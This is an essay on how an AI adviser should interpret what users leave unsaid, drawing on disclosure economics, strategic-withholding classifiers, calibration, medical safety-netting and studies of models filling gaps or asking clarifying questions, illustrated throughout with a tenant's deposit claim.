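### When the speaker may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, that would change their firm's share price without changing its earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Models of this kind also assume that someone without information can't prove that he lacks it, as Dye spells out in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When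 There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015).

Return to products with a quality between 0 and 100, but suppose that only half of the sellers have proof. Sellers with proof will show it if their quality is above some cut-off, *c*, and stay silent if it is below. A seller exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, so *c* has to equal the average quality of all the silent sellers. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives this condition in a more general form. Here it becomes:

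*c* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *c*/100 × *c*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *c*/100)

The numerator adds the contributions of sellers without proof, whose quality averages 50, and sellers hiding a quality below *c*, whose quality averages *c*/2. The denominator is the share of all sellers who are silent. The equation simplifies to *c*² + 200*c* − 10,000 = 0, which gives a cut-off of about 41.

Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 have no proof of quality and must stay silent. Another 207 could prove their quality but choose to stay silent because it is below 41. The remaining 293 show their proof. Buyers therefore value silent sellers at 41, which is correct on average. Most of the silent sellers are hiding nothing. A buyer who assumed the worst and valued them all at 0 would undervalue the 500 without proof by 50 points on average.

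The result depends heavily on how likely a seller is to have proof, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| Chance that a seller has proof | Value of a silent seller's product | Share of silent sellers who are hiding proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

The table reflects two effects. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that, with the cut-off held fixed, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the speaker is more likely to be informed. Silence is then worth less to sellers, so more of them speak. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes this second effect as a speaker becoming less selective as the chance of having evidence rises.

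A tenant has the equivalent of proof when she knows whether she owes rent, knows that it matters and can show it. Before anyone asks, many tenants don't meet all three conditions, so an adviser should interpret their silence much as buyers do in the top rows. Asking her clearly about rent lets her know that it matters, which moves her down the table. Some tenants still can't reach the bottom row because they paid in cash or have lost access to their accounts.

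Punishing concealment can encourage it. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller whom investigators catch withholding information has to compensate the buyer. Over a wide range of cases, higher compensation makes sellers disclose less often. Buyers expect to receive some of the compensation, so they pay more to silent sellers, which makes silence more attractive. This effect depends on the money going to the buyer, and an AI adviser has no comparable claim on its users. But anyone designing a penalty for omissions should first work out how it changes what people gain by staying silent.

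People can also reveal a concealed fact when the listener has reason to fear something worse. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes investors who learn bad news independently. Managers then reveal that things are not as bad as investors feared, which shows that the managers had been withholding information. Similarly, a tenant who has said nothing about rent may reply "it was only one month" when the assistant mentions that landlords can deduct several months' arrears. The assistant learns the decisive fact but not why she left it out, since she may have only just discovered that it matters.

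### Do people treat silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in the laboratory. In the main sessions, as described in the paper's 2018 version, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired them at random and showed one player in each pair, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or leave the message blank. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for guesses closer to the true number, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

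If unravelling were complete, every sender with a 2 or higher would report it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank. After each round, some groups were told the true number and others were told nothing. The table shows how often senders reported each number in the groups whose members switched between sending and receiving.

| Sender's number | Reported, without feedback | Reported, with feedback |
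|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 94.9% |

Unravelling began at the top, as the theory predicts, but stopped before it reached the 2s. Receivers were too trusting of blanks. Without feedback, they guessed 2.28 on average, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.80. A version with ten numbers produced a similar gap (3.42 against 2.62).

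Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and Jin and colleagues conclude that hiding middling numbers was a sensible response to the guesses. Receivers predicted senders' behaviour less accurately. In the groups that switched roles without feedback, receivers thought senders had reported about 28 per cent of the 2s, when the true figure was 43 per cent. They therefore overestimated how often a blank concealed a 2 rather than a 1, even after playing as senders themselves.

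Feedback after every round did help receivers guess more accurately. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 when the sender left the number blank, close to the true average of 1.46. Those without feedback guessed 2.09 when the true average was 1.67. Raising the stakes tenfold for one extra decision did not significantly reduce receivers' losses. Showing people how often senders had reported each number did not significantly improve guesses or reporting in the 2018 results, although the researchers had called such summaries effective in an earlier article for VoxEU.

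An AI adviser is usually in the position of the receivers without feedback. If the tenant loses her claim because of the arrears, she may never return to say so. The experiment is still a poor argument for treating her silence as an admission. Every receiver knew that the sender had a number, so the game excluded the innocent explanations that Dye's model allows. Even then, always guessing 1 would have been too harsh, since the blanks concealed quite a few 2s and some higher numbers.

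### Decision rules that don't reward a blank

Lenders and colleges can't rely on applicants to reason their way to full disclosure, but they can design a decision rule that makes hiding information pointless. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that accept or reject applicants who can omit information but not falsify it. The problem is hard because some honest applicants have gaps in their records, so the program can't simply reject everyone who leaves a blank.

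Their example uses two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. A college wants to accept anyone with a high SAT score, and anyone who took only the ACT and scored high. It wants to reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score, but they can leave out the SAT and look exactly like those who never took it. The college must therefore accept both groups or reject both. With the numbers in the example, it makes fewer errors by rejecting both, so a good applicant who took only the ACT is rejected because others might be hiding a low SAT score.

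Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a rule truthful if revealing more can never hurt the applicant. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the rule accepts application *x* and 0 if it rejects it. A truthful rule has *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x*′ is *x* with some entries left blank. They develop three methods that satisfy this condition.

MINCUT decides which of all possible applications to accept. It minimizes errors under the rule that it never accepts a reduced version of an application it would reject in full. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a standard problem of splitting a network in two by removing links with the least total weight. The method is optimal if the college knows how common each kind of applicant is. It performs badly when data is limited and applications have many possible entries, because some new applications are then unlike any in the data.

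Hill-climbing combines several simpler rules. Each rule uses a fixed set of entries and rejects anyone who leaves any of them blank. An applicant succeeds if any rule accepts her, so filling in an extra entry can't hurt her chances. The method trains each rule in turn on the people all the others reject, and repeats this until accuracy stops improving.

Incentive-compatible logistic regression adapts a common statistical method that adds up weighted entries to produce a score. It codes every entry as zero or more, never gives an entry a negative weight and counts a blank as zero, so filling in a blank can't lower the score. When a high value should count against an applicant, as with existing debt, the program can add a reversed entry that gives more points for less debt. A blank then scores no better than the worst answer, which is how Grossman's customers treat an unlabelled box.

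The researchers tested these methods on credit applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They selected equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right about half the time, and deleted 20 per cent of the entries at random to imitate honest gaps. They measured accuracy when applicants reported everything they had and when applicants hid entries if doing so would improve their chances. The table compares ordinary logistic regression, which filled each blank with the average or most common value, with the incentive-compatible version. Both used all the available entries, sorted into categories.

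| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, strategic applicants | Incentive-compatible method, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants strategically left out entries, the ordinary method became almost useless on the Polish and Taiwanese data. Protecting against this lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 3 percentage points when applicants were honest. No method was best in every test. Hill-climbing was the most consistent when the program used only four entries, while MINCUT did little better than guessing when the program used all of them.

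Filling a blank with an average value is risky because anyone whose true value is worse than average gains by hiding it. In two of the tests with four entries, the ordinary method happened to fill blanks with values that counted against the applicant. Applicants then had little reason to hide anything, and the ordinary method did about as well as hill-climbing. An AI adviser that assumes an unmentioned rent account is in order makes the riskier choice, because it fills the blank with a favourable value.

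The simulated strategic applicants in these tests knew the rule and responded perfectly, so real applicants might exploit the ordinary method less thoroughly. Entries were also deleted at random, whereas real gaps are often more common in particular groups. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if a program accepted someone who reported nothing, everyone could get in by reporting nothing.

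### When does a user gain by hiding something?

A loan applicant wants the loan whether or not she can repay it, but a tenant deciding whether to make a claim usually benefits from an accurate estimate of her chances. If she mentions the arrears, the assistant's estimate falls, but she avoids wasting time on a claim she would lose. Her interests resemble those of the receiver in the experiment, who earned more when the guess was accurate. For advice like this, the condition that revealing more must never hurt should apply to what happens to the user, not to how encouraging the answer sounds.

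Most of the omissions in the Oxford trial and the LexPilot experiment also had nothing to do with incentives. A tenant who doesn't know that rent affects her deposit won't mention it just because the adviser holds silence against her. Grossman's sellers volunteer the facts that help them, but the Californian tenant who broke her lease because of violence may not mention the violence. An adviser who assumes she is hiding something unfavorable would then mistake a fact that helps her case for one that hurts it.

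The user again has a motive to hide facts when she wants something other than a correct answer. She may want approval, such as hearing that she was right to stop paying. She may want a verdict to forward to the landlord, or a document such as a summary of her rental history for her next landlord, who can't easily check it. In each case she benefits from a more favourable reply even if it is false, as Grossman's seller does.

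A user has less reason to hide facts when the reader already knows them. If she asks for a letter telling her old landlord that she paid all the rent, he can check his own records, so a false claim would gain her little. She could gain more by hiding facts in the summary for the next landlord, so the assistant has more reason to ask for evidence before presenting her account there as fact.

An assistant can apply the condition from Krishnaswamy and colleagues by comparing how it would help two tenants who both owe rent, only one of whom says so. If it writes a confident letter for the silent tenant and refuses to help the other, it rewards silence. It could instead offer both a letter asking the landlord to return the deposit or itemise the deductions, without asserting that the rent is paid. For the tenant who admits the debt, it can also work out how much to ask for. If her deposit was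 £1,200 and she owes £900, she can ask for £300, provided there are no other valid deductions. She then benefits from disclosing the debt, and the assistant doesn't have to accuse either tenant of hiding anything.

Typed statements are a weak basis for unravelling, which requires claims that the listener can check. A tenant who owes rent can type "I paid everything" as easily as one who doesn't. If an assistant refused to believe anything without a bank statement, it would penalise people who paid in cash or have good reasons for privacy.

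Treating silence as guilt would harm far more people, since most of the silent tenants in the earlier invented example owed nothing. If the adviser asked all of them about rent, each would only need to give a short reply.

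## How confident should the answer be, and when should it be conditional?

After estimating how likely the tenant is to owe rent, an assistant still has to estimate how likely she is to get her money back. She wins, for this example, if she recovers more than half of her deposit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of tenants without arrears win, and the others lose because their landlords prove damage or charge for cleaning. Of the tenants with arrears, a quarter owe less than half the deposit, and 80 per cent of those get the rest of it back. Then 20 per cent of tenants with arrears win.

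The assistant doesn't know which group she belongs to. Its overall confidence should be the average of the two chances, weighted by how likely she is to be in each group:

P(win) = P(no arrears) × 0.8 + P(arrears) × 0.2

After her first message, the chance that she was in arrears was about 23 per cent. Overall confidence is therefore 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 66 per cent. If the assistant asks and she denies owing rent, the chance of arrears falls to 7 per cent and confidence rises to about 76 per cent. If she avoids the question, the chance of arrears is 69 per cent and confidence drops to about 39 per cent. The same rule covers more than two possibilities, such as no debt, a small debt and a large one, with a term for each.

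The assistant's confidence can't rise above 80 per cent here, because it is an average and 80 is the largest number in it. Thinking harder about her message might correct a legal mistake in the 80 per cent figure. But once the law is right, the gap between 66 and 80 depends on her rent account, and the message contains nothing more about that. The remaining 20 points depend on things like the state of the carpets and the landlord's photographs. If an assistant becomes surer than this just by reasoning for longer, it has probably started to treat one of its assumptions as a fact.

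A conditional answer is more useful than an average when the user can find out the fact it depends on. Of the 620 silent tenants, 480 have an 80 per cent chance of winning and 140 have a 20 per cent chance. About 412 would win, so an assistant that told each of them "66 per cent" would be perfectly calibrated. But most of them could find out which group they are in, so the assistant helps them more by giving both figures and saying what separates the groups. The average is better when nobody in the conversation can find out the fact, or when someone else has to act on the estimate, such as a law centre deciding which of many claimants to see first.

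### When the weights are guesswork

An assistant will often have no measured rates to put into the formula. The three patterns of tenant behaviour compared earlier gave an 8, 23 or 69 per cent chance of arrears, which would make overall confidence 75, 66 or 39 per cent. If the assistant can't rule any of them out, it should say that her chances are somewhere between 39 and 75 per cent. If it can't defend any weights, the range runs from 20 per cent in the worst case to 80 per cent in the best.

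A range that wide sounds evasive unless the adviser explains it. The tenant learns almost nothing from "between 20 and 80 per cent", but if the adviser says "80 per cent if you had paid all your rent, 20 if you hadn't", she knows to check her rent payments. The range also widens with every possibility the adviser admits, and it drops to zero at the bottom if one of them is that she invented the tenancy. The adviser has to stop at the worst plausible case, and deciding what is plausible already requires a rough judgement of how likely each possibility is.

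In a reversal test, the adviser works out how bad a hidden fact would have to be to change the advice, which doesn't require knowing how common that fact is. Suppose a tenant's deposit was £1,200, she has an 80 per cent chance of recovering whatever the landlord owes her after deducting unpaid rent, and a claim would cost her £300 in fees and lost pay. The claim is worth making if 0.8 × (1,200 − unpaid rent) is more than 300, which means she owes less than £825. If her rent was £900 a month, one missed payment would reverse the advice, so the answer should address unpaid rent.

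If a claim would cost her only £20, it would remain worthwhile until the debt reached £1,175. She should then still claim, but for a smaller amount because of the same missed payment.

### Writing the condition into the answer

Good conditional advice states its assumption, gives the answer under that assumption, says what changes if it is false, and tells the user how to check. A lawyer's opinion on assumed facts can often stop after the first two, because its reader usually has a lawyer too. The tenant needs the others. Here is a poor answer to her question:

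> From what you describe, you may well have a good case, although every tenancy is different and I'm not a lawyer. I'd suggest writing to your landlord to ask for the full deposit back, and starting a claim if you don't hear back within 14 days.

And a better one:

> If you owed no rent when the tenancy ended, you will probably get most of the deposit back. If you did owe rent, the landlord can take it out of the deposit first. For example, if you owed £900 and the deposit was £1,200, you could claim at most £300, which may not be worth the cost. You can check this by adding up the rent due until the tenancy legally ended, which can be later than the day you moved out, and comparing it with the payments on your bank statements.

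The better answer is also more confident, because each of its statements is firm once the tenant knows which one applies to her. Its last sentence can alert a tenant who left without proper notice, because it leads her to compare dates and payments rather than rely on her belief that she is paid up. The poor answer hedges three times without mentioning rent, and its recommendation to ask for the full deposit makes sense only if she has paid everything she owes.

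Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, studied how AI models explain other people's behaviour. They wrote 24 short questions about situations that supported several explanations, such as a supervisor turning cold for no stated reason, and put each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. In 63 of the 72 responses, the model used words like "maybe" or "possibly" but built the answer around a single explanation. Just as many responses recommended a course of action that assumed one explanation was right. When a user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini wrote that it would "lean more toward" one explanation, then recommended a gentle conversation that would suit only that one.

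Yuan and colleagues count nine responses as leaving the matter genuinely open, but their figures for each model suggest at most three. All 24 Gemini responses and 23 of GPT's 24 gave advice that assumed an explanation, and 22 of Claude's 24 hedged around one. One author did all the coding, though, and the responses date from March 2025. The questions also had no answer that anyone could look up, so the rates may differ for a question about a deposit.

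The study does suggest checking a draft answer by ignoring its hedges and seeing whether the recommendation would still suit the user if the other explanation were true. Yuan and colleagues advise designers to separate what the user reported from what the model inferred, and to avoid recommendations that depend on one unverified reading. Asking the landlord for an itemised list of deductions passes this check because it is sensible whether or not the tenant owes rent.

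### Conditions the user can check only later

Sometimes nobody can check the decisive fact on the day. General practitioners handle this with safety-netting. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, define safety-netting advice as information that helps patients recognise when they need more medical help, because their condition hasn't improved, has changed or is worrying them. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* distinguishes it from an ordinary follow-up appointment by its conditional form, "if x happens then do y". According to *Governing the attention dividend*, the advice should cover what the doctor has ruled out, what is still uncertain, which symptoms the patient should come back for and when, and who is responsible for following up.

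Safety-netting can correct a mistake even if nobody finds out what caused it. In the Oxford trial, the chatbot mistook a patient's bleed on the brain for a migraine. A patient like that would have been safer if the chatbot had added that a sudden headache or growing drowsiness needs emergency care. Similarly, an adviser could tell the tenant, "If the landlord sends a list of deductions that includes rent, look at this again before you pay any fee." The warning helps her if she doesn't know about the debt or thinks it irrelevant, and if she is hiding it, she can act on the warning without admitting anything.

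*Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* examined recorded calls with British GPs and found safety-netting advice, which tells patients when to seek further help, in 60.4 per cent of them. Of 93 pieces of advice, 60 contained something specific. All 8 pieces given with the diagnosis were specific, as were 43 of the 62 given with the treatment plan, but 13 of the 19 given at the close of the call were generic. An assistant should probably attach each warning to the step it concerns, since a closing "get back to me if anything changes" doesn't tell the user what to look for.

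Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) note in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* that doctors don't always tell patients the diagnosis is uncertain, although guidance recommends it. This makes safety-netting advice less effective, because a patient who thinks the diagnosis is settled has less reason to watch for signs that it is wrong.

Recordings and interviews like these show what doctors say, but not whether it prevents harm. The method also relies on patients to do some of the work. *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care* warns that people who are less able to manage their own care or speak up for themselves, including some with serious mental illness or learning disabilities, are at greater risk of bad outcomes. The same concern applies to a chatbot's users, who have to come back on their own initiative.

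### Do models leave the gap open?

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model that answers without enough information has in effect answered a different question from the user's. The assistant in the first example answered "Will a tenant who has paid all her rent get her deposit back?" Huang and colleagues point out that this substitution is hard to notice. A clear request with a missing fact shows no sign of the gap, unlike an ambiguous request, which has two visible readings. A model can assume the missing fact and still sound confident.

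Filling gaps often works, which helps explain why developers tolerate it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements that a developer might have for software that explains code, plans trips or describes products, and left some of them out of the instructions. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That figure measures how often models correctly guessed what a developer wanted, though Lou and Shin cite it as the rate at which models silently supply missing facts.

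Models were best at guessing requirements about format (70.7 per cent) and much worse at guessing those that apply only in some situations (22.9 per cent). Unpaid rent resembles the second kind, because it matters only for some tenants. When Yang and colleagues switched to a newer version of a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An assistant that happens to mention unpaid rent now may therefore stop doing so after an update.

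*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite skill, holding back a definite answer when the question doesn't support one. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one question, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from.

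When one of these reasoning models was allowed to think for longer, it became more accurate on answerable questions but abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes less. It often expressed doubts in its reasoning that it left out of the final answer, and it sometimes invented information the question lacked. The 80 per cent ceiling should expose this error. The test also counted a response with caveats as an abstention, so the poor answer to the tenant might have passed.

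The models in that test are now old, and later work shows that reasoning training need not have this effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers one remedy. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single question with a missing premise is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

Instructions can correct part of the problem. In a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), researchers gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the parts that the material didn't cover. When the researchers added one sentence instructing it to stay within the material, the rate fell to zero. With the same sentence, a small Llama model's rate fell from 90 per cent to 6 per cent, but it also held back on 7 per cent of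 the parts it could have answered.

In that pilot, the model was given the material and could see where it ended. A user's message doesn't show what has been left out, and an instruction seems to help less there. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering from documents, describes questions with missing details as the hardest category for every model. It adds that the competition's organisers saw models commit to one plausible reading even when instructed to ask for more information.

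Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, argue that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't act on it. When they asked ten older models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most identified between 60 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When the same models were asked to answer the questions, they almost always did so directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in only about 5 per cent of ambiguous cases. But in the judging task, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of the apparent recognition may be a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever the prompt raises the possibility.

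Newer models still fill gaps in what users tell them, though some do it much less than others. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and looked for confident answers that ignored the gap. When models from other companies judged the responses, the rate of such answers was 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 21 per cent for Grok 4.3, 30 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 33 per cent for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's rate was only 14 per cent when it judged its own answers.

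Two problems bias Afrasyab's figures in opposite directions. Of 33 shortened messages he checked, 14 were still answerable, so some confident answers may have been fine. But the judges were lenient. In a sample of 50 responses, they accepted 66 to 84 per cent as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52 per cent.

Ordinary requests give assistants many chances to make this error. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better.

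An assistant that doesn't ask can at least state its assumptions. *AgentHabit* (2026), a comparison of how AI agents handle everyday tasks, reports that the larger GPT and Claude models tend to do this, while Qwen and Google models often fill in missing information without mentioning it.

Stating an assumption may not be enough, though. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions to three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. Their citations remained about as accurate as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question. For three of the four kinds of omission, reports by agents that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because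 agents notice only the more serious gaps, which would hurt any report. Even so, a long report based on one stated assumption is of little use to a reader for whom that assumption is false because, unlike conditional advice, it doesn't say what would change otherwise.

### Objections to conditional answers

An answer with too many branches is hard to use. If rent, notice, damage and cleaning can each be in order or not, there are 16 combinations, too many to address separately. But one answer can cover most of them, because all four facts matter mainly by changing the total the landlord can deduct. The assistant can tell the tenant to subtract that total from the deposit, and name rent as the item she is most likely to have overlooked.

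The weighted average also helps the assistant decide which facts to give a branch. The possibility of arrears lowers her chances by 14 points, from 80 per cent to 66. An equally damaging fact with only a 1 per cent chance of being true would lower them by about half a point, and the assistant could leave it to the safety net. It should still mention an unlikely fact if missing it would be disastrous, for the same reason that doctors test for pregnancy even after a patient denies being pregnant.

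Developers can't avoid this choice by putting every possible condition in the assistant's instructions. Yang and colleagues found that models followed instructions less reliably as the number of requirements grew, with performance falling by as much as 19 per cent.

Another complaint is that caveats carry no information, which is true of blanket caveats. If an assistant adds "this depends on your circumstances" to every answer, the phrase is no evidence that anything is missing. A refusal to answer can be almost as uninformative. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Abstention rates ranged from 0 to 63 per cent when the right answer was present, and rose by only about 5 percentage points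 on average when it was removed.

The most cautious model, which Wilcox and colleagues call ChatGPT Astra, abstained 63 per cent of the time when the right answer was there and about 74 per cent when it was missing. The ratio is less than 1.2, so an abstention raises the odds that the right answer is missing by less than a fifth. Some of the model's caution may have been justified, since a model that doesn't know an obscure finding has reason to abstain even when the right answer is there. But a user who sees only the abstention can't tell which reason applies. "This depends on whether you owed rent" avoids the problem because it names something the user can check, and because an assistant that uses it properly won't attach it to a question about how to contact the deposit scheme.

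The most troublesome objection is that an assistant that names the decisive fact also tells the user which answer to give. Suppose the assistant explains that unpaid rent would defeat the claim, then asks whether the tenant owes any. Suppose also that this raises the share of tenants who deny owing rent, among those who haven't mentioned their arrears, from 25 per cent to 75 per cent. A denial would then leave an 18 per cent chance of arrears and raise overall confidence from 66 per cent to only 69 per cent, whereas a denial in answer to a neutral question would raise it to 76 per cent. An assistant that intends to ask should therefore ask before explaining what depends on the answer.

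The objection is much weaker when the assistant gives a conditional answer instead of asking. The tenant doesn't have to reply, and if she deliberately follows the wrong branch, she misleads only herself. The rental history for her next landlord is an exception because it could mislead the landlord. There the assistant can attribute the claim to her, for example by writing "the tenant states that she owed no rent", even if she would prefer "the tenant owed no rent".

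## When should the assistant ask, and what should it ask first?

A conditional answer leaves the tenant to look up the decisive fact herself. The assistant could instead ask her for it, which takes some of her time but may lead her to a better decision. How much better depends on the choice she faces, so the calculation needs a few more invented figures.

Suppose the landlord offers her £500 to settle, and the offer stands whatever she tells the assistant. A claim would cost her £150 in fees and lost pay. She would receive £1,000 if she won and nothing if she lost. As before, tenants without arrears win 80 per cent of the time and tenants with arrears win 20 per cent. The assistant's overall confidence after her first message is 66 per cent, or 66.45 before rounding.

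| What the assistant knows | Value of taking the offer | Expected value of claiming |
|---|---|---|
| She owes no rent | £500 | £650 |
| She owes rent | £500 | £50 |
| Nothing about her rent | £500 | £514.50 |

If she has to decide now, she should claim, though the expected outcome is only slightly better than settling for £500. If the assistant could first learn for certain whether she owes rent, it would advise her to claim if she doesn't and to take the £500 if she does. Of such tenants, 77 per cent don't owe rent and 23 per cent do, so the average outcome would be about £616, which is £102 better than deciding now. This improvement in the expected outcome from asking first is called the value of information. All of it comes from tenants who owe rent, each of whom gains £450 by settling instead of claiming.

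Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s, to AI agents. If *V* is the expected value of the best available action, then for a question *q*:

value of *q* = sum over possible answers of P(answer) × *V*(after that answer) − *V*(now)

Some answers will be false. With the rates assumed earlier, 105 of the 140 silent tenants who owe rent either admit it or avoid the question, and they gain £450 each by settling. The other 35 deny it and make a poor claim, as they would have done anyway. About ten tenants who owe nothing also avoid the question, and they lose £150 each if the assistant tells them to settle. Asking is still worth an average of about £74 for each of the 620 silent tenants.

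If the landlord had offered £700, the question would be worth nothing. A claim is worth at most £650, so she should take the money whatever the answer, even though the assistant would learn just as much about her rent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the many systems that ask whatever they expect to reduce their uncertainty most, which can favour questions with no bearing on the task. In the limiting case, given in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it is authorised to do, nor the value of any action, so the question can't be worth asking for its information.

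People may follow a similar rule in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when the action that seems best could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information.

The assistant can't do any of this arithmetic without knowing about the £500. If the tenant asks only whether her claim will succeed, a sensible first question may be whether the landlord has offered her anything.

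### When to stop

Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the value of each question. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs, and repeats this until no question's value exceeds the penalty. A fixed penalty can account for the user's time, but it doesn't account for the possibility that she will close the window when she sees another question.

Let *V*₀ be the value of deciding now, *V*₁ the expected value of deciding after the answer, *c* the cost of her time, *r* the chance that she quits and *u* what she ends up with if she does. The assistant should ask only if:

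(1 − *r*) × *V*₁ + *r* × *u* − *c* > *V*₀

For the tenant, *V*₀ is £514.50 and *V*₁, which allows for false answers, is about £588. If her time is worth £2 and quitting means she drops the matter and gets nothing, the question is worth asking as long as the chance that she quits is below about 12 per cent. If quitting means she takes the £500, the limit rises to about 81 per cent.

Later questions are usually less useful but can just as easily make her quit. Suppose asking about the carpets is worth £10 but has a 2 per cent chance of making her quit with nothing. That risk costs about £12 and her time another £2, so the assistant should stop asking and answer.

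An assistant that looks only one question ahead may stop asking too early. Suppose, in the example of the £700 offer, that a tenant who owes no rent and left no damage would win 95 per cent of the time. Her claim would be worth £800, so she should refuse the offer. But learning only that she owes no rent, or only that she left no damage, wouldn't be enough to justify refusing. The assistant would have to value the two questions together to see that they are worth asking.

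Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the quantities in their rule. The model lists the possible situations with a probability for each, predicts the replies to each candidate question, and estimates how those replies would change the probabilities. They tested the rule on guessing games, diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, mostly against methods that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a chosen level of confidence. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned of these methods in 18 of 20 comparisons.

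One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a patient, worth 10. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. The same threshold applies to both tasks, though a mistake about the patient matters ten times as much. But the researchers supplied those stakes, and with a real user the assistant would have to learn or guess them.

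### How systems choose the next question

*InfoGatherer* (2026) presents a system that searches legal or medical reference works and builds a network linking possible conclusions to facts the user could report. For a patient with a sore throat and a cough, the conclusions might be allergy, flu and COVID, and one of the facts might be loss of smell.

The system represents ignorance using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of conclusions without dividing it among them. Suppose the landlord's reason for keeping the deposit could be rent, damage or cleaning. Based on the evidence, the system might assign 0.4 to rent and 0.6 to "one of the three". To get a single figure for each reason, it splits the 0.6 equally, so rent gets 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. It stops asking when a conclusion reaches 0.85, and gives no answer if none does within 15 turns.

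The system chooses a question by working out how each possible answer would change its beliefs. It first tries to reduce vagueness, meaning belief assigned to large groups of possible conclusions, and then conflict between specific conclusions. If a user replies "I think I was up to date", only part of the belief moves to "rent paid". If her answer contradicts earlier evidence, the conflicting belief goes back to "don't know". This suits an adviser whose users may be mistaken, because contradictions make the adviser less confident.

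The researchers turned bar exam and medical exam questions into short opening messages and gave the remaining facts to a simulated client. Using the small model GPT-5 nano, the system reached the right answer in 66.5 per cent of the legal cases, after 5.9 turns on average. When the same model was just told to ask or answer as it saw fit, it was right in 17.1 per cent, after an average of 2.6 turns. In medicine, the system was right in 69.3 per cent of cases, compared with 41.6 per cent for the model without it. A version that used ordinary probabilities instead of Dempster–Shafer theory scored 61.3 per cent in law, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the design.

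The exam questions came with a list of possible answers, but a tenant's message doesn't. The 0.85 threshold is also the same whatever the stakes, so the system would question a tenant as much over £20 as over £1,000.

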